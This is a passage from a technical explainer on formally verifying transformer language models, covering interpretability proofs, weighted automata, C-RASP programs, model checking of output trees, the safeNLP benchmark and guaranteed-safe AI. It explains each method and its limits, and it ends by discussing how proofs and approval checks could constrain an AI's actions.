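Beyond the first layer, the results are also not proofs in the usual sense, because they rely on an error estimate from samples, which can miss the largest error. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error this introduces, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks. They also give an analytical bound that avoids sampling, but on a small test model the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 percent of that bound, so using the bound would probably certify far fewer results.

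The first-layer results don't need this estimate, and they show a difference between two of GPT-2's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) that ordinary inspection missed. Earlier researchers had identified both heads as detectors of repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the behaviour of one head on all 60 test prompts and of the other on only one prompt.

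### A stand-in for one layer

Another approach is to leave attention out. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify single layers and ask whether a network used to interpret a language model is faithful to that model.

Neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a label, such as "mold growth", and people read the active labels as an account of what the model is computing. A transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a token's vector. For GPT-2, each has 24,576 features.

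The property should hold for all paraphrases of a sentence. If each of ten words has five synonyms, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, versions. For each word, Ladner and Althoff propose enclosing its starting vector and those of its synonyms in a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them. Together, the hulls cover all 60 million versions using only 60 vectors.

A full proof would then carry this set through the model to the chosen layer. Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, and that bounds on attention often become too loose to be useful. They therefore run a selection of paraphrases through the model and record the vector of one target word at that layer. The input set for the proof is a box that spans the smallest to the largest value of each of the vector's 768 entries across the paraphrases.

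The box contains every paraphrase they ran, and one could compare the stand-in with the layer directly on those. The proof extends the comparison to all the other points in the box. An unlisted paraphrase might fall inside the box, but this is not guaranteed.

The verifier then bounds the difference network, which runs the MLP and the transcoder on the same input and subtracts their outputs. Bounding each one separately would not account for the shared input.

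A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the layer if every number in its output is within δ of the layer's for every input in the box. The verifier CORA tries to prove this for some δ, then tries a smaller δ if it succeeds or a larger one if it fails. An attack searches for inputs where the two outputs differ most, and the largest difference it finds is a lower bound on δ.

For layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's δ is typically below 1, which is similar to how much the model's own vectors change when a sentence is paraphrased. The gap widens in later layers. Loose bounds are not the only cause, because the attacks also find larger differences there.

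Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the difference set. The table gives the median δ they could prove when every number may change by the same amount.

| Allowed change | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At least three quarters of the sentences have a value of exactly 51,200, which is the search's first guess of 100 doubled nine times. The figure therefore probably reflects the steps of the search more than the autoencoder. Retraining helped with larger changes but made the match worse for the smallest.

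On the boxes built from paraphrases, retraining reduced the proved gap by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay among the strongest throughout the box. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, because its predicted next token changes for 21 percent of the paraphrases that replace a single word.

The method was also run on an autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At layer 1, with one synonym replaced, the median proved gap was 0.225 and attacks found differences of 0.055. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the median proved gap was 1.94 and attacks found differences of 0.19. In that case, the verifier could not determine which of 131,037 features, out of 131,072, were active.

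These proofs cover less of the language model than its size suggests. The autoencoder proofs compare an autoencoder's output with its input, so the verified network contains none of Llama's layers. Llama only supplied the vectors that define the boxes. The GPT-2 transcoder proofs do include the model's own MLP.

To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block on a box of inputs and checking that its outputs fit inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging a box loosens the bounds on its block's outputs, and those bounds may then no longer fit inside the next box.

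### From attention to a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers. To find the value of a text, one multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the text and adds the products. If these values are probabilities, the automaton describes a random source of text, and existing algorithms can compare two such automata or check their properties.

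The translation first rewrites attention as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a running weighted average of their values. Suppose two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 0 and 4. After the first token, the average is 0. The second token has three quarters of the total weight, so the new average is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 4 = 3, the same result attention gives.

The paper's formula wrongly divides by the total weight once more at the end, which would give 0.75 here. Omitting that division fixes the formula. The update also uses the last token's query, which is not yet available to a network that processes tokens from left to right. The network could instead keep a separate average for each possible last token.

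The next step builds a table, the Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. Consider a source that stops with probability ½ at each step and otherwise writes a or b with probability ¼ each:

| Beginning | Ending: nothing | Ending: a | Ending: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
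| a | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| b | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the table has rank 1 and an automaton with one state reproduces it. In general, the rank is the number of states needed. If the rank is too high, the method keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, and the automaton only approximates it.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it has 2.5 billion entries when beginnings and endings are at most one token long, and about 6 × 10^18 when they are at most two. At four bytes per entry, the larger table would take about 26 billion gigabytes. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

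Their transformer is also much simpler than GPT-2. It has one attention layer, no MLP and no information about token positions, so "dog bites man" and "bites dog man" produce the same output. A proof about the automaton would hold even for this model only up to the approximation error.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs come from a distribution close to that of a known automaton. The test needs only samples, so it would work on models whose weights are secret. However, the number of samples also grows exponentially with length, and the test can only show that the two distributions are probably close.

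### Programs that count tokens

C-RASP is a small programming language for tasks that transformers can learn. Its main operation counts how many tokens up to the current position meet a condition. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program that checks whether square brackets are properly matched:

opened = number of "[" so far,
closed = number of "]" so far,
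violation = (opened < closed),
accept = (no violation so far) and (opened = closed).

On the text []][ the program runs as follows.

| Token | Opened | Closed | Violation | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the text because of the earlier violation.

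Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, where each count is defined as the previous count plus 0 or 1. The model checker Kind 2 then searches for a text that violates a property. For example, it can check whether two programs accept the same texts, so that the shorter one can replace the longer.

In this model, the number of states does not grow exponentially with the length of the text. The bracket program uses three counters (the third counts violations), and after 100 tokens each is between 0 and 100. That gives at most about a million states, compared with 2^100 possible texts. A larger vocabulary adds counters only if the rules count the new tokens separately. But the counters have no upper limit, and no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program even whether the set of texts it accepts is trivial. On the paper's benchmarks, learning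 and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds.

The proofs cover the program, not a trained transformer. Existing translations from transformers to programs work only for idealised transformers, so Jiang and colleagues learn each program from example texts that it should accept or reject. A transformer trained on the same examples may behave differently on other texts.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has a similar gap. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies a component built for the paper to close quotation marks, but the model's original mechanism for the task remains alongside it. The proof covers a declared set of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set.

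### A tree of possible outputs

One can also run the model and record what it might write, instead of translating it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a fixed text such as "The player won because". Each possible next token leads to a new state, which branches in the same way, and the model's probabilities label the transitions. The result is a tree-shaped Markov chain, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a state with a given property.

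With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the full tree would have about 3 × 10^22 texts after five steps. Gross and colleagues therefore keep only the likeliest tokens at each step, until their probabilities add up to a threshold or there are k of them. One extra state collects everything left out. With at most k choices over L steps, the tree has at most

(k^(L+1) − 1)/(k − 1) + (k^L − 1)/(k − 1)

states, where the second term counts the extra states. For k = 15 and L = 5, this is 867,857.

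The largest tree, for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, had 260,351 states. Building it took about 6.4 hours, and checking it took another 7.2. The probability of reaching a text that leans towards male terms was 3.65 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for female terms.

These figures apply to the original model, but they are only lower limits on the true probabilities. This test used a threshold of 80 percent. If each step keeps exactly that much of the probability, 0.8^5, or 33 percent, remains after five tokens, and the other 67 percent may contain many more gendered texts. A readability test used a threshold of 60 percent over ten tokens, so its tree might cover less than 1 percent of the probability.

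Even the number of steps is uncertain. One tree has a listed length of two tokens and up to nine choices per step, which should give at most 101 states, but it has 911 states and 1,730 transitions. These are exactly the numbers expected for three tokens, so the other trees may also be one token deeper than stated.

Each result also holds for only one starting text. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with similar words, the probability of male terms was much higher for "athlete" or "champ" than for "contestant" or "jock". Covering all similar prompts would require a separate tree for each.

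### What "all rephrasings" becomes

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 verification competition shows how a requirement about sentences turns into one about numbers. One of its two datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human, since European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other concerns requests for medical advice. A classifier should recognise such a question however the user phrases it. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's designers turned this into a property:

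1. Take a sentence from the dataset, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite the sentence.
3. Use another network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points.
5. Prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

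The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is much larger.

The proof therefore covers all points in the box rather than all rephrasings. A rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that are not rephrasings. In two dimensions, for example, a box around variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) includes (0, 1), which might represent a sentence with a different meaning or no sentence at all.

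A counterexample is therefore harder to interpret here than for an image. Any list of 784 brightness values is an image, but a list of 30 numbers need not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier may give a wrong answer at a point that no user's input could produce.

### Harm without a formula

For safeNLP, the output is easy to specify because the classifier has only two possible answers. Proving that a language model never writes anything harmful would require S to be the set of all harmful texts, which nobody has formally defined.

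A list of forbidden words would not be enough, because harm depends on who reads a text and what they do with it. The same instructions for growing bacteria can help a student or someone who wants to make a weapon. A harmful plan can also be spread over several answers, each harmless on its own. This is the same problem as defining a picture of a dog, but people also disagree about what counts as harm.

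One could use another network to classify texts as harmful, or use a numerical score, as Gross and colleagues do for gendered terms. This makes the property exact, but a proof then shows only that the model never writes anything the scorer rejects. The model could still write harmful text that the scorer accepts, and a verifier's search for counterexamples would not flag it, because the search relies on the same scorer.

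Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI reply that a proof doesn't need a definition of harmful text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification can then concern physical quantities, such as a temperature or the distance between two aircraft.

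Verisig's quadrotor is a small example of this approach. Its equations of motion are the world model, and staying within 0.32 metres of the planned path is the specification. For a language model that operates machinery or makes payments, the specification could restrict the model's actions rather than its text, for instance by requiring a person's approval for any payment above a set limit. A short program that checks every payment could enforce this, and one would have to verify only that program, not the language model.

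In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro extend proof certificates from verifiers to whole programs. They argue that even an untrusted AI could write a program together with a checkable proof that the program meets a specification.

The guaranteed-safe approach answers the objection for tasks whose effects people can model and measure. It works less well when the system's output is advice, because the world model must predict what people will do with that advice. Even for the single pilot in VerticalCAS, the tools proved safety for only two ways of flying. A world model for a public chatbot would have to cover everyone who might read its answers. Without such a model, the approach can protect particular systems, such as the payment program, but cannot prove that the chatbot's answers are harmless.
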